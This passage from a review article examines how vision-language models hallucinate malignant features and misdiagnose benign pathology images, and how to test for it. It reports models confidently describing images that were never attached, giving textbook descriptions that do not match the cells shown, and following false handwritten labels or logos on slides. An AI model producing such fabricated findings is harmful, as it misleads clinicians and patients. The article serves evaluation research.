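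The two pathologists who marked answers right or wrong used a stricter rule, under which any hallucinated part of an answer to an open-ended question made the whole answer wrong. On the 101 questions about microscopic appearance where they agreed, PathChat was right on 73.3% and GPT-4V on 22.8%. The share marked wrong is not a hallucination rate for either model, because an answer could also fail by missing the question. It is especially misleading for GPT-4V, which refused 38 of the 260 questions even after repeated attempts, because the pathologists were given these refusals to mark like any other answer. A test of false claims should code refusals separately. Both models are now of historical interest, but the rule that one hallucinated part makes an answer wrong is worth keeping for measuring the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination.

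### Correct answers with faulty descriptions

A model can answer correctly and still describe things that aren't in the image. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4V 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge and asked it to describe the image, recall the relevant knowledge and then reason to an answer. It answered 81.6% correctly, slightly more than physicians without reference materials (77.8%). Its image description was flawed in 27.2% of those correct answers (about 46 of 169), while its recall of medical knowledge was flawed in only 8.9%.

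This is the clearest early evidence that a multiple-choice score doesn't show whether the model described the image correctly. But the 27.2% figure shouldn't be applied to pathology. Only 17 of the questions were in pathology, and "flawed" included descriptions that merely missed minor details as well as those that reported things not present. One physician judged each question. When a second physician rated the 34 internal-medicine cases, agreement was lowest on the image descriptions, the part of the output that matters most here (kappa 0.470, compared with 0.562 for the recalled knowledge and 0.698 for the reasoning).

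Kukuljan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on labeled images of 11 blood cell types and asked it to classify cells and explain its decisions. An expert rated 110 explanations from 1 (excellent) to 5 (misleading), half for correctly classified cells and half for misclassified ones. The average rating was 1.1 for explanations of correct classifications and 2.8 for explanations of wrong ones. The expert rated 30% of the explanations of wrong classifications poor or misleading.

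The errors in the model's descriptions matched the wrong labels it had chosen. It described the nucleus of one misclassified cell, a metamyelocyte (an immature white blood cell), as segmented, although the nucleus was kidney-shaped and in one piece. It described the granules of a misclassified eosinophil as fine and non-eosinophilic, although eosinophils are known for their coarse, bright granules. Kukuljan and colleagues conclude that the model often gave a textbook description of the cell type it had chosen instead of describing the cell in the picture.

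If that is so, the excellent ratings for correctly identified cells are weak evidence that the model described what it saw. A textbook description of a neutrophil will fit nearly any neutrophil, whether or not the model looked at its nucleus. A claim-by-claim check can show only that the description was true. Telling a recited description from an observed one requires cells or tissues that depart from the textbook, such as a benign lesion with one alarming feature or a cancer that lacks a usual one.

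The 30% overstates the share of bad explanations in ordinary use, because the study deliberately chose misclassified cells for half of its sample of 110. On the main test set, the further-trained model had a weighted F1 of about 0.74, which is close to accuracy when all classes are the same size. If roughly a quarter of cells are misclassified, about 8% of all explanations would be poor or misleading. On images from another laboratory, the score fell to 0.50, which would put the share nearer 15%. Neither estimate transfers to HE tissue, because the study had one rater and used single cells from blood smears.

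The model's confidence did not predict the expert's rating of its explanation (the correlation was −0.01), so a tester who has time to check only some descriptions should choose them at random rather than pick those with the lowest confidence.

### Normal and benign tissue

Claims about malignant features are easiest to test on tissue that has none. Mavrych, Yousef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual recognition limitations in multimodal large language models*, used only normal tissue, though their aim was to see whether chatbots could help teach histology. They photographed 48 slides of epithelial, connective, muscle and nervous tissue, mostly stained with HE, at three magnifications each, for a total of 144 images. Four models received the three images of each slide as a set and were asked to identify the tissue, describe a marked structure and give its function. Three professors, who did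 not know which model had answered, graded each answer from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), for a total of 1,728 grades.

| Model, June–July 2025 | Mean grade | Graded correct (3 or 4) | Graded poor (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.35 | 80.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.76 | 63.0% | 28.5% |
| Copilot | 2.76 | 58.8% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.55 | 50.7% | 42.4% |

The models were wrong about normal tissue quite often, even under favorable conditions. The images were sharp, the samples came from a teaching collection, and Mavrych and colleagues kept only images on which the experts fully agreed. But the models were consumer chatbots from mid-2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

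The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the models received the three magnifications of each slide together, which makes 48 cases rather than 144. The reported agreement between the professors is also inconsistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it is 0.945 to 0.989 in the results but 0.562 to 0.931 in the conclusion. The first range would mean that personal judgment barely affected the grades, while the low end of the second would mean that it did affect them for at least one model. The raw data are public, so someone could check which range is correct.

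The study comes close to measuring false signs of cancer, but the professors did not record them separately from other errors. A model that reported atypical nuclei in healthy epithelium would probably have received a low grade, but so would one that mistook cartilage for bone. The models were also never asked for a full description. A question about a marked structure directs the model to one place and leaves it less room to invent findings than "describe this image" does.

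Lucassen and colleagues' results on common moles come closest to measuring how often models invent signs of cancer in free descriptions of benign lesions. The two models made 1.0 and 0.9 factual errors per report, and the pathologists' reports had 0.5, so perhaps half of the models' apparent errors were within the range of ordinary disagreement. The others may include invented atypia or mitoses, as well as trivial errors such as a wrong word for the mole's shape. Recording whether each error was a malignant feature would have answered the question with almost no extra work.

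## Measuring false reports of malignancy on benign tissue

The usual measure of false alarms on benign tissue is specificity, the share of benign cases the model classifies as benign. Its counterpart is sensitivity, the share of cancers the model classifies as cancer.

Specificity is normally the share of benign cases that a model calls benign. For free descriptions, the equivalent is the share of benign cases whose description contains no false malignant feature. This standard is harder to meet because a description contains several claims, any of which can be wrong. Nearly all published figures concern benign-or-malignant verdicts, so they probably understate how often a full description of benign tissue contains something false.

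### Which benign cases to include

A test set made up only of cancers cannot reveal whether a model also reports cancer in benign tissue. Adding normal tissue helps only if the model gets the same question about it. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's diagnostic potential for pathology images*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 26 normal images and 18 images of disease. They asked whether each disease image showed a tumor, and if so which kind, but for the normal images they asked only which organ the tissue came from. GPT-4 therefore had little opportunity to report a tumor in normal tissue, and its overall accuracy of 0.64 does not show how often it would do so.

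Benign and malignant cases should also come from the same laboratories and scanners, at the same magnification. Otherwise a model can separate the two groups by color or sharpness.

Benign tissue that resembles cancer, such as healing ulcers, scarred glands and crushed lymphocytes, is a harder test than normal tissue. So are precancerous changes that have not become invasive. Ding and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose between high-grade dysplasia, a severe precancerous change, and adenocarcinoma in colon biopsies. In July 2024 it recognized all 20 cancers but called 10 of the 20 dysplasias cancer. The images were 300 pixels wide at roughly 3 micrometers per pixel, so a nucleus spanned about three pixels, and GPT-4 had to judge mostly from the arrangement of the glands.

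*Applications of Large Language Models in Pathology* (Cheng, 2024) cites an even earlier test on 100 photographs of colorectal polyps, in which ChatGPT detected adenomas with 74% sensitivity and 36% specificity. The low specificity was an early sign of overcalling. Adenomas are benign, although they can turn into cancer, so the test did not measure the rate of false cancer diagnoses.

Measured specificity depends largely on the mix of easy and hard cases in the test set. A model with 98% specificity on normal tissue and 70% on imitators (benign tissue that resembles cancer) would have an overall specificity of 95% on a test set with nine normal cases for every imitator, but 84% on an even mix. Because a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix, testers should report specificity separately for normal tissue, inflamed or healing tissue, benign tumors and known imitators.

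### How the question changes the answer

A tester can ask about the same benign slide in several ways, and each can lead to error differently. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), which covers everyday photographs, has separate sets of questions for absent objects unrelated to the scene and absent objects that would fit it, such as a chair beside a table. Another set assumes the absent object is there. The scheme adapts easily to pathology, as in the questions below for a slide of normal colon.

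| Question | Correct response | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe this image." | A description with no malignant features | The model volunteers features that are not there |
| "Is there cartilage?" | No | A general habit of answering yes |
| "Is there necrosis?" | No | A guess from what pathology texts usually mention |
| "Where is the necrosis?" | There is none | The model accepts the premise of the question |
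| "Is this benign or malignant?" | Benign | A leaning towards one verdict, or a misreading |

The size of the effect is clearest in a test of small open models by McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* They took 50 breast patches with invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer, and 50 without cancer, and asked about each patch in six ways. They reported the number of correct answers and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of cancer verdicts that are right. With 50 patches of each kind and no refusals, those two numbers also fix the false alarms. If $C$ of the 100 answers are correct, the number of cancers found is

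$$TP = \frac{F_1\,(100 - C)}{2\,(1 - F_1)},$$

and the number of false alarms is $50 - (C - TP)$. For MedGemma, when it had to answer in one word, this gives the following.

| Question | Correct, of 100 | Cancers found, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A) Carcinoma B) No carcinoma | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A) No carcinoma B) Carcinoma | 52 | 16 | 14 |
| Is there evidence of invasive ductal carcinoma? | 47 | 13 | 16 |
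| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 46 | 7 | 11 |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | about 43 | about 37 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 54 | about 49 | about 45 |

Accuracy barely changed, while false alarms rose from none to about 45 of 50. The wording changed how readily MedGemma reported disease but hardly affected its ability to tell the two groups apart. A paper could report perfect specificity using only the first question, or about 10% using only the last. The last two questions are slightly unfair, since breast tissue without cancer can still be abnormal.

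Swapping the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, raised false alarms from 0 to about 39 for LLaVA, a general-purpose model in the same test. LLaVA chose option B for every patch in one order and for most patches in the other, so its apparent specificity came largely from a preference for the second option. Testers who use multiple choice should run both orders and report the results separately.

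MedGemma refused to answer for 97 of the 100 patches when McLaughlin and colleagues asked directly about carcinoma without the one-word instruction. A refusal is not a false report of malignancy, but counting refusals as correct "benign" answers would give a model that never answers a specificity of 100%.

McLaughlin and colleagues also had the models write free descriptions, then used GPT-5.1 to determine from them whether cancer was present. The results on breast tissue stayed near chance, so the short questions had evidently not suppressed an ability to detect cancer, at least in models this small (4 to 7 billion parameters).

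Open descriptions usually produce more false findings than yes/no questions. The best comparison comes from *HalluCXR*, a study of chest X-rays, in which GPT-5.1 made at least one error in 86.9% of its open descriptions, 29.8% of its yes/no answers and 96.5% of its differential diagnoses (lists of diseases that could explain the image). The last figure is inflated because a proper differential includes diseases the patient does not have.

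The data in *HalluCXR* cast doubt on its recommendation of yes/no questions as an inexpensive first defense. The correct answer to 79% of those questions was "yes". Gemini 3 Flash mostly answered "yes" regardless of the image, and its error rate was 20.8%, close to the 21% a model would get by always answering "yes". On benign tissue, where the correct answer to questions about malignant features is nearly always "no", the same habit would make most of its answers false reports of malignancy. On the normal X-rays, where the automated check could detect only invented findings, not omissions, Gemini 3 Flash erred in 89.1% of its outputs across the three kinds of question, and GPT-5.1 in 54.0%.

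Questions that presuppose the finding are the least fair test of a model, but users often ask them. One example is "How extensive is the necrosis?", which ANTONI-α answered with a percentage. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) includes a case from everyday photographs in which a model was asked for the position of a license plate. The model wrote in its reasoning that there was none, then looked for a substitute among nearby signs and gave a position anyway. A model can therefore state in its reasoning that a feature is absent and still report it because the question requires an answer. Testers should include some questions of this kind and keep their results separate from those of neutral questions.

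### Six general-purpose models on breast tissue

The May 2026 breast study by Güler and colleagues is the most detailed published test of false cancer verdicts by general-purpose models. They used 58 HE images (26 malignant, 32 benign) from a public collection at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each of six models classified every image five times, in separate sessions with no memory of earlier answers. The prompt required a verdict of "malignant" or "benign", a confidence from 0 to 100, and one of five reasons: nuclear features, global structure, texture, cell distribution or uncertain guess.

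Given only the image, the models called benign cases malignant in 422 of 960 readings (44%). They missed cancer in 110 of 780 readings (14%). Results varied widely between models, as the majority verdict over five runs shows.

| Model, March 2026 | Cancers correctly called malignant | Benign cases correctly called benign (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 34.4% (11 of 32) |
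| ChatGPT 5.3 | 100% | 68.8% (22 of 32) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9% | 78.1% (25 of 32) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |

The sixth model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right in 67.6% of its individual readings.

Unlike most of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards "benign". Its specificity was higher than ChatGPT 5.3's, but it was a much worse model. If a model ignores the image and calls a fixed share of cases malignant, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% on average. Haiku's add up to 105%, so it hardly distinguished benign from malignant cases, whereas ChatGPT 5.3's add up to 169%. Specificity should therefore always be reported with sensitivity.

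The models called a benign image malignant in 422 readings and cited nuclear features as the reason in about 183 of them (43.4%). They also cited nuclear features in about 353 (52.7%) of their 670 correct cancer verdicts. Malignant verdicts that cited the nuclei were therefore only slightly more reliable than malignant verdicts overall, with about 34% wrong compared with 39%.

Confidence also did little to distinguish correct readings from wrong ones. It averaged 79.8 across the models and was only 5.6 points higher for correct readings (roughly 82 against 76). Repeated runs were more informative. Across all models and images, a model's five verdicts on the same image differed in 40.5% of cases. Haiku changed its verdict on 86.2% of the images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 2 of 58. A single run per image would therefore have given a somewhat arbitrary result for several of these models.

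Güler and colleagues then added a nuclear mask, a black-and-white picture marking where many of the nuclei are. The mask did not help, as it should have if the models had trouble finding nuclei. Accuracy went from 69.4% without the mask to 68.0% with it, and false alarms went from 422 to 413. ChatGPT 5.3 got worse, with 42 readings changing from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. When the models saw only the mask, overall accuracy fell to 49.6%.

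With the mask, the models raised about as many false alarms as before, but they cited nuclear features in 61.5% of them, up from 43.4%. The models apparently chose their reasons partly based on what the input emphasized, which is a good argument against reading a stated reason as an account of how the model reached its verdict. The experiment is weak evidence about whether better markings would help, because the masks were incomplete and showed no glands.

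Having models choose from five boxes also limits what the study can show about free descriptions. A model that picks "nuclear features" has not claimed that the nuclei are large, dark or dividing. Güler and colleagues chose the boxes partly to leave less room for hallucination. A model that wrongly says "malignant" would very likely invent supporting features if it had to write a paragraph, but the study did not test this.

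Gemini 3.1 Pro's perfect score should be treated with caution because the images have been public since 2008 and their original file names contain the diagnosis. Güler and colleagues argue against simple memorization because Gemini performed at chance on the mask files, whose names carry the same labels. This makes it unlikely that Gemini relied on file names, but the stained images and their diagnoses may still have been in its training data. Specialist programs have exceeded 96% accuracy on the same collection, so a very high score is possible without memorization. Testing on new, unpublished slides would settle whether memorization explains the score, and testers should rename their files in any case.

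### The same models on other tests

Newer versions have replaced all six models. The results would be a poor guide to these successors even if the versions had changed little, because a model's tendency to favor benign or malignant answers can reverse from one test to the next. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on dermoscopy, magnified photographs of the skin surface, with 26 melanomas and 26 benign lesions. Its specificity was again 100%, but its sensitivity was 15.4%, so it called nearly everything benign. Of two models newer than those in the breast study, Claude Opus 4.7 had a specificity of 65.4% and a sensitivity of 61.5%, and GPT-5.4 had a specificity of 76.9% and a sensitivity of 38.5%. These figures can't be carried over to histology, but they suggest that the newer models were not free of false alarms on medical images in general.

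GPT-5 shows the same kind of reversal. *Large Language Models Utility for Rapid On-Site Evaluation in Interventional Pulmonology* tested models on loose cells collected from the lungs and chest. The "thinking" version of ChatGPT-5 caught every case that was not benign, but its specificity was 0.30. Gemini 2.5 had a specificity of 0.20. The cytologists' reports had a specificity of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 0.71. The published rates imply that ChatGPT-5 got three of ten benign samples right and Gemini got two, so the exact values mean little, though the direction is clear.

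By contrast, GPT-5 was cautious on tissue sections. In *DALPHIN*, Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026) collected 300 cases from six institutions, 68 of them without a neoplasm (a benign or malignant tumor), and asked models whether one was present. Pathologists also read 115 of the cases, which makes this the best available comparison between models and people.

| Reader, 115 cases | Correct when there was no neoplasm (36 cases) | Correct when there was one (79 cases) |
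|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 98.7% |
| PathChat+ | 77.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| Pathology residents | 77.7% | 95.3% |
| Subspecialty experts | 91.7% | 97.5% |

PathChat+, a successor to PathChat, was about as specific as the residents, and the experts disagreed with the reference in about 8% of the cases without a neoplasm. Some of the models' false alarms are therefore probably due to difficult images, but Gemini's specificity of 50% is too low to be explained that way.

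Many neoplasms are benign, so a model that wrongly reports a neoplasm has not necessarily reported cancer. Lems and colleagues therefore also asked whether each tumor was benign, uncertain, in situ (confined to where it arose) or malignant. Their percentages correspond to 56 benign tumors, of which Gemini called 11 malignant, PathChat+ 9 and GPT-5 6. GPT-5 made this error least often of the three, but it also called 53 of 158 malignant tumors benign. When the pathologists were wrong, they more often chose "uncertain" or "in situ", which PathChat+ never used. A pathologist's error of this kind would often lead to a second look or another test, whereas a wrong answer of "malignant" might not.

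All these cases were chosen to be recognizable, and the pathologists who contributed them also picked the regions shown to the models. Routine slides would probably produce more false reports of malignancy. The answers were short, so the benchmark can't show whether the models would have described malignant features in the cases they got right.

Specialist software can achieve much higher specificity on a narrower task. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a program for prostate biopsies correctly identified 38 of 41 benign slides and all 109 cancers. The consensus of 11 pathologists was right on 39 of the benign slides and 107 of the cancers.

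### From specificity to false alarms in practice

Test sets usually contain far more cancer than routine work does, and this makes false alarms look less troublesome than they are. What a user needs to know is the positive predictive value, the share of "malignant" verdicts that are correct:

$$PPV = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)},$$

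where $\pi$ is the prevalence, the share of cases that are cancer.

If Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed as it did in the breast study on 1,000 cases, 10% of them malignant, it would correctly identify all 100 cancers. It would also call 65.6% of the 900 benign cases malignant, or about 590 cases. Only 100 of its roughly 690 malignant verdicts would be right, a positive predictive value of about 14%. In the study itself, where 45% of the images were malignant, its positive predictive value was 55%.

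| Specificity, with 100% sensitivity | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, breast) | about 590 | 14% |
| 68.8% (ChatGPT 5.3, breast) | about 280 | 26% |
| 92.7% (specialist program, prostate) | about 66 | 60% |

Even the specialist program would be wrong in two of every five malignant verdicts at this prevalence. That error rate may be acceptable if a pathologist checks each verdict, but it would not be for reports that go straight to a surgeon.

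Small test sets are the other problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in the majority verdicts on 32 benign cases, but a model with a modest error rate could manage that by luck. If its true rate of false alarms is $p$, the chance of 32 correct verdicts in a row is $(1-p)^{32}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/32} \approx 0.089.$$

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. At 10% prevalence, that rate would mean about 80 false alarms per 1,000 cases and a positive predictive value near 55%. Finding no errors in $n$ cases rules out rates above about $3/n$, so a tester needs about 300 benign cases with no errors to show a rate below 1%.

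Running 32 images five times each still yields only 32 cases, because repeated runs measure the model's consistency on those images and add no new kinds of tissue. Multiple patches from one patient don't count as separate cases either. The uncertainty is even wider when the model makes errors. Sonnet's 11 correct verdicts out of 32 are consistent with a true specificity anywhere from about 20% to 52%, so the study shows that specificity was low but cannot estimate it precisely.

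Splitting the results by type of benign tissue requires enough cases of each type. If a set of 300 benign slides includes only ten healing ulcers, a model that makes no errors on those ten could still have an error rate as high as about 26% on healing ulcers.

### Writing on the slide

Pen marks can also make a test on benign tissue go wrong. Pathologists often write on glass slides or circle areas, and the scanner captures the marks. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues checked 3,795 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and found marks on 11.6% on average, and on 32.8% of the prostate slides. At five German institutions, 18.1% of slides had marks, and two thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

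In 2024, the team then tested whether such text affects Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, making 3,888 observations on 72 cases. In the first part, the models had to give the stage of a colorectal cancer, the number of lymph nodes containing tumor, or the mutation in a thyroid cancer. Each slide appeared with no label, with a correct handwritten label and with a false one. With false labels, all three models scored 0%. With correct labels, the two Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o 84%.

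The second part watermarked slides of ovarian and prostate cancer with the logos of two invented hospitals, a "National Ovarian Cancer Center" and a "National Prostate Cancer Center". A logo is much weaker evidence than a pathologist's note, since it could appear on any slide from that hospital, but the models still relied on it. Their accuracy was 90%, 90% and 100% when the logo named the right organ, and 9%, 7% and 0% when it named the wrong one.

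Telling the models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks did not significantly improve their accuracy when misleading text was present. Accuracy rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. The models could also flag conflicts between text and tissue, but they flagged slides with false labels significantly more often than unlabeled slides only in the mutation task.

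None of the tasks required the models to choose between benign and malignant, so the experiment did not measure a rate of false cancer reports. The lymph-node task came closest, because a false label could overstate the number of tumor-bearing nodes on the slide. The three models are also long out of date, so the size of the effect is only of historical interest. According to EKFZ for Digital Health, a research center in Dresden, the journal *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025 under another title, so the two versions could be mistaken for separate studies.

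A tester can easily crop away labels and pen marks before measuring specificity. This matters because a benign slide marked "no tumor" makes a model look better than it is, while one with a suspicious area circled may make it look worse. To measure the effect in a current model, the tester can take benign slides that the model describes correctly, add a handwritten "carcinoma" at the edge of each image, and count how many of the new descriptions include malignant features.

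## Testing whether the answer depends on the slide

A model that copies a handwritten label is using the image, but models can also answer many questions about a slide, and describe signs of cancer, by relying on the language prior instead. A few inexpensive tests can measure how much they rely on it.

### How the language prior adds features

Whether a model writes that mitoses are present depends on how well the statement fits the text so far and on what the image adds. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine the two:

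$$\frac{P(F\mid I,T)}{P(\bar F\mid I,T)}=\frac{P(F\mid T)}{P(\bar F\mid T)}\times\frac{P(I\mid F,T)}{P(I\mid \bar F,T)}.$$

Here $F$ means the feature is present, $\bar F$ means it is absent, $I$ is the image, and $T$ is the text so far. The first factor on the right is the language prior, expressed as odds, and the second is the evidence from the image.

Suppose 80% of training texts that begin like the model's description go on to mention mitoses, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. If the model can detect that the tissue contains none, the image might multiply those odds by 1/40, which lowers the probability to about 9%. If the image is too coarse to show mitoses, or the model has learned to give it little weight, the multiplier is close to 1 and the probability stays near 80%. The model will then usually report mitoses, whether the slide shows a cancer or a healthy gland. VLMs don't carry out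 this calculation explicitly, but it shows how a model can report a feature that isn't there without misreading anything in the image.

The prior is especially misleading on benign tissue, because many training collections draw on the tumors in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA).

### Six controls

Each control changes one thing about a question and keeps the rest the same. The basic measurements are blind accuracy (accuracy with the image removed or blanked) and multimodal gain (accuracy with the image minus blind accuracy).

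| Control | What it isolates | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | What the question and answer options give away | A refusal counts as a wrong answer and makes the model look dependent on the image |
| Send a blank image | The content of the image, as opposed to having one at all | Models may respond oddly to an input unlike anything in training |
| Swap in another slide | Whether the model needs this patient's tissue or just any tissue | The other slide may show the same finding |
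| Shift the answer options | A preference for a letter or position | Applies only to multiple choice |
| Replace the correct option with "none of the above" | Whether the model can reject every wrong answer | Models may have seldom met this option in training |
| Paraphrase the question | The effect of wording | A model that ignores the slide can still be perfectly consistent |

The image controls can give conflicting results. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran all of them on the small test set of PathMMU, a collection of multiple-choice pathology questions on which guessing scores about 23%. (A different Zhang and colleagues wrote *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*.) The results for three of their models show how much the choice of control matters.

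| Accuracy on PathMMU's small test set | Right image | No image | Blank image | Wrong image, same subset | Wrong image, other subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathGen-LLaVA (pathology-tuned) | 62.6% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Patho-R1-7B (pathology-tuned) | 63.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (general-purpose) | 48.6% | 35.1% | 9.0% | 34.2% | 36.6% |

Compared with no image, the right image raised PathGen-LLaVA's accuracy by 11.4 points and a wrong image raised it by 5 to 6, so about half of its apparent gain came from having any image in the input. Patho-R1 did worse with a wrong image than with none, which is a better sign because it suggests that the model's answers depend on what the image shows.

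Qwen2-VL scored 9.0% with a blank image, far below chance, which suggests that it refused to answer or gave unusable answers. Using the blank control alone would have put its multimodal gain at almost 40 points, compared with 12 to 14 using the other controls. It is safer to run at least two controls, one that removes the image and one that swaps it for another.

The same study also blurred the images step by step, and several models kept much of their accuracy under strong blur. Blurring is particularly useful for testing questions about mitoses and nucleoli because it removes small features before it obscures the outline of the tissue.

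Researchers score image-swap tests in two ways. The tests in the table above keep the original answer key, so a high score after a swap is a bad sign. *Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering* (January 2024) instead rewarded models for noticing that the image didn't match the question, so a high score is good. It applied swaps and a separate "none of the above" test to PathVQA and two other medical question sets. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.4% on the swap test and 44.4% when "none of the above" was correct.

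### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

If a model describes an image that was never there, every visual detail must come from the prior. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) tested for this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, each about an image that the team never attached. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The "mirage rate" is the share of responses that did neither.

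On average, the models confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as evaluation prompts commonly do, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were asked what type of tissue a histology slide showed. GPT-5 named the outer part of the kidney, citing glomeruli and tubules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, citing branching fibers, central nuclei, striations and intercalated discs. Each description would be a good one if the slide showed the tissue named. Neither includes a sign of cancer, but the models weren't asked for a diagnosis.

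To see which diagnoses a model invents, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe and diagnose the image. They did this 200 times each for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diagnoses of disease were more common in total, with carcinoma and melanoma among the most frequent.

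That bias may be a reasonable guess, since people seldom request a diagnosis of a pathology image unless something looked suspicious. But the model presented the guess as an observation. On a real benign slide, the evidence in the image would have to outweigh the same bias for the model to answer correctly.

The models flagged missing images more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that developers use. Adding a line that said there was one attachment was enough to make them describe missing images again. Hospital software that loses an image before it reaches the model could still receive a complete description, so testers should log whether each image arrived.

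A model's accuracy without an image also depends on the wording of the prompt. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both by silently leaving out the image and by saying it was missing and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower when they asked for a guess on all three benchmarks, including MicroVQA, which covers microscopy. They think a model asked to guess reasons cautiously from the question itself, while a model that acts as if it had an image also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark. In support of this, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

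This explanation is inferred from scores, and the extra sentence may have lowered accuracy for another reason. Either way, asking the model to guess can make blind accuracy too low and multimodal gain too high. Testers should send exactly the same prompt with and without the image.

On MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 61.5% with them. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's accuracy without images exceeded its gain from adding them, but Gemini 3 Pro seems to be an exception by their own counts. It answered 335 questions correctly without images (32%) and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of almost 37 points.

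They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. With images, the models answered between 15.4% and 23.2% of the remaining 240 questions correctly. The 20% expected from guessing among five options is a misleading baseline for these scores, because the filter kept only questions that every model had answered wrongly without images. A model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero.

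The same behavior may also occur when an image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) used simple classifiers to detect it from the internal activations of two open models that had been given an image. The best accuracies ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the model and the activations used. That is too low to flag individual descriptions reliably, but a variant based on differences in activations did much better.

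### SlideChat with and without the slide

SlideChat, an open assistant for whole slides, is the clearest case of a pathology model whose benchmark score hardly depends on the slide. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,227 multiple-choice questions from SlideBench, a benchmark built from TCGA slides.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SlideChat with the slide | 74.82% |
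| SlideChat without the slide | 74.41% |
| SlideChat's language model before tuning, without the slide | 43.52% |
| Always choosing the most common answer letter | 40.7% |

SlideChat answered five more of the 1,227 questions correctly with the slide than without it. Giving it the wrong slide made no measurable difference either, even on questions about grade and stage. Before tuning, its language model, Qwen2.5-7B, did little better than always choosing the same letter, so about 31 points of SlideChat's score come from patterns it learned during tuning. Some of these patterns may be real knowledge of pathology, but SlideChat could use them without the slide.

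SlideChat could have given different answers with and without the slide even though its accuracy was the same. It may have got some questions right only with the slide and about as many right only without it, so testers should also report how many individual answers change. The accuracy of WSI-LLaVA, the other slide assistant in the study, fell by a few points without the slide, a statistically significant drop.

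Reordering the answer options lowered accuracy significantly even though their content was unchanged, so part of the original score must have come from the position of the answers. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, SlideChat's accuracy fell below the 40.7% baseline. This matters for benign tissue because a model that always picks the most plausible of the other options instead of "none of the above" will choose a disease whenever those options are all diseases.

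Zhang and colleagues also paraphrased questions for SlideChat, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and a text-only version of Qwen3. Between 8% and 23% of answers changed, but accuracy did not measurably change. Accuracy can stay the same because some answers go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right, and some move from one wrong option to another. When the sentences framing the question changed too, 25% of answers changed. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would not show these changes.

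A low flip rate isn't evidence that a model uses the image, because a model that ignores the slide has one less reason to change its answer. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, found that flip rates differed 11-fold between models and also measured how stable the answers were without the image. If a model's answers are equally stable with and without the image, their consistency may come from the text alone.

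Memorization can also raise scores when the image is withheld. Zhang, Kang and colleagues found in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) that 92.3% to 100% of test cases in TCGA-based benchmarks overlapped with training cases. A model trained on a patient's report may recall the answer if the question contains enough identifying detail. Removing the image doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or relied on general expectations about the disease.

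### PathBind and the "domain training illusion"

General-purpose models gain more from images than SlideChat did on SlideBench, but they also answer many questions correctly without them. In the PathMMU study above, Zhang and colleagues tested models on five public benchmarks (PathMMU, Quilt-VQA, PathVQA, and parts of MedXpertQA and OmniMedVQA). Without images, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53.5% and GPT-5.4 averaged 46.9%, while guessing would average 32.2%. With images, the two models averaged 76.0% and 68.1%, respectively.

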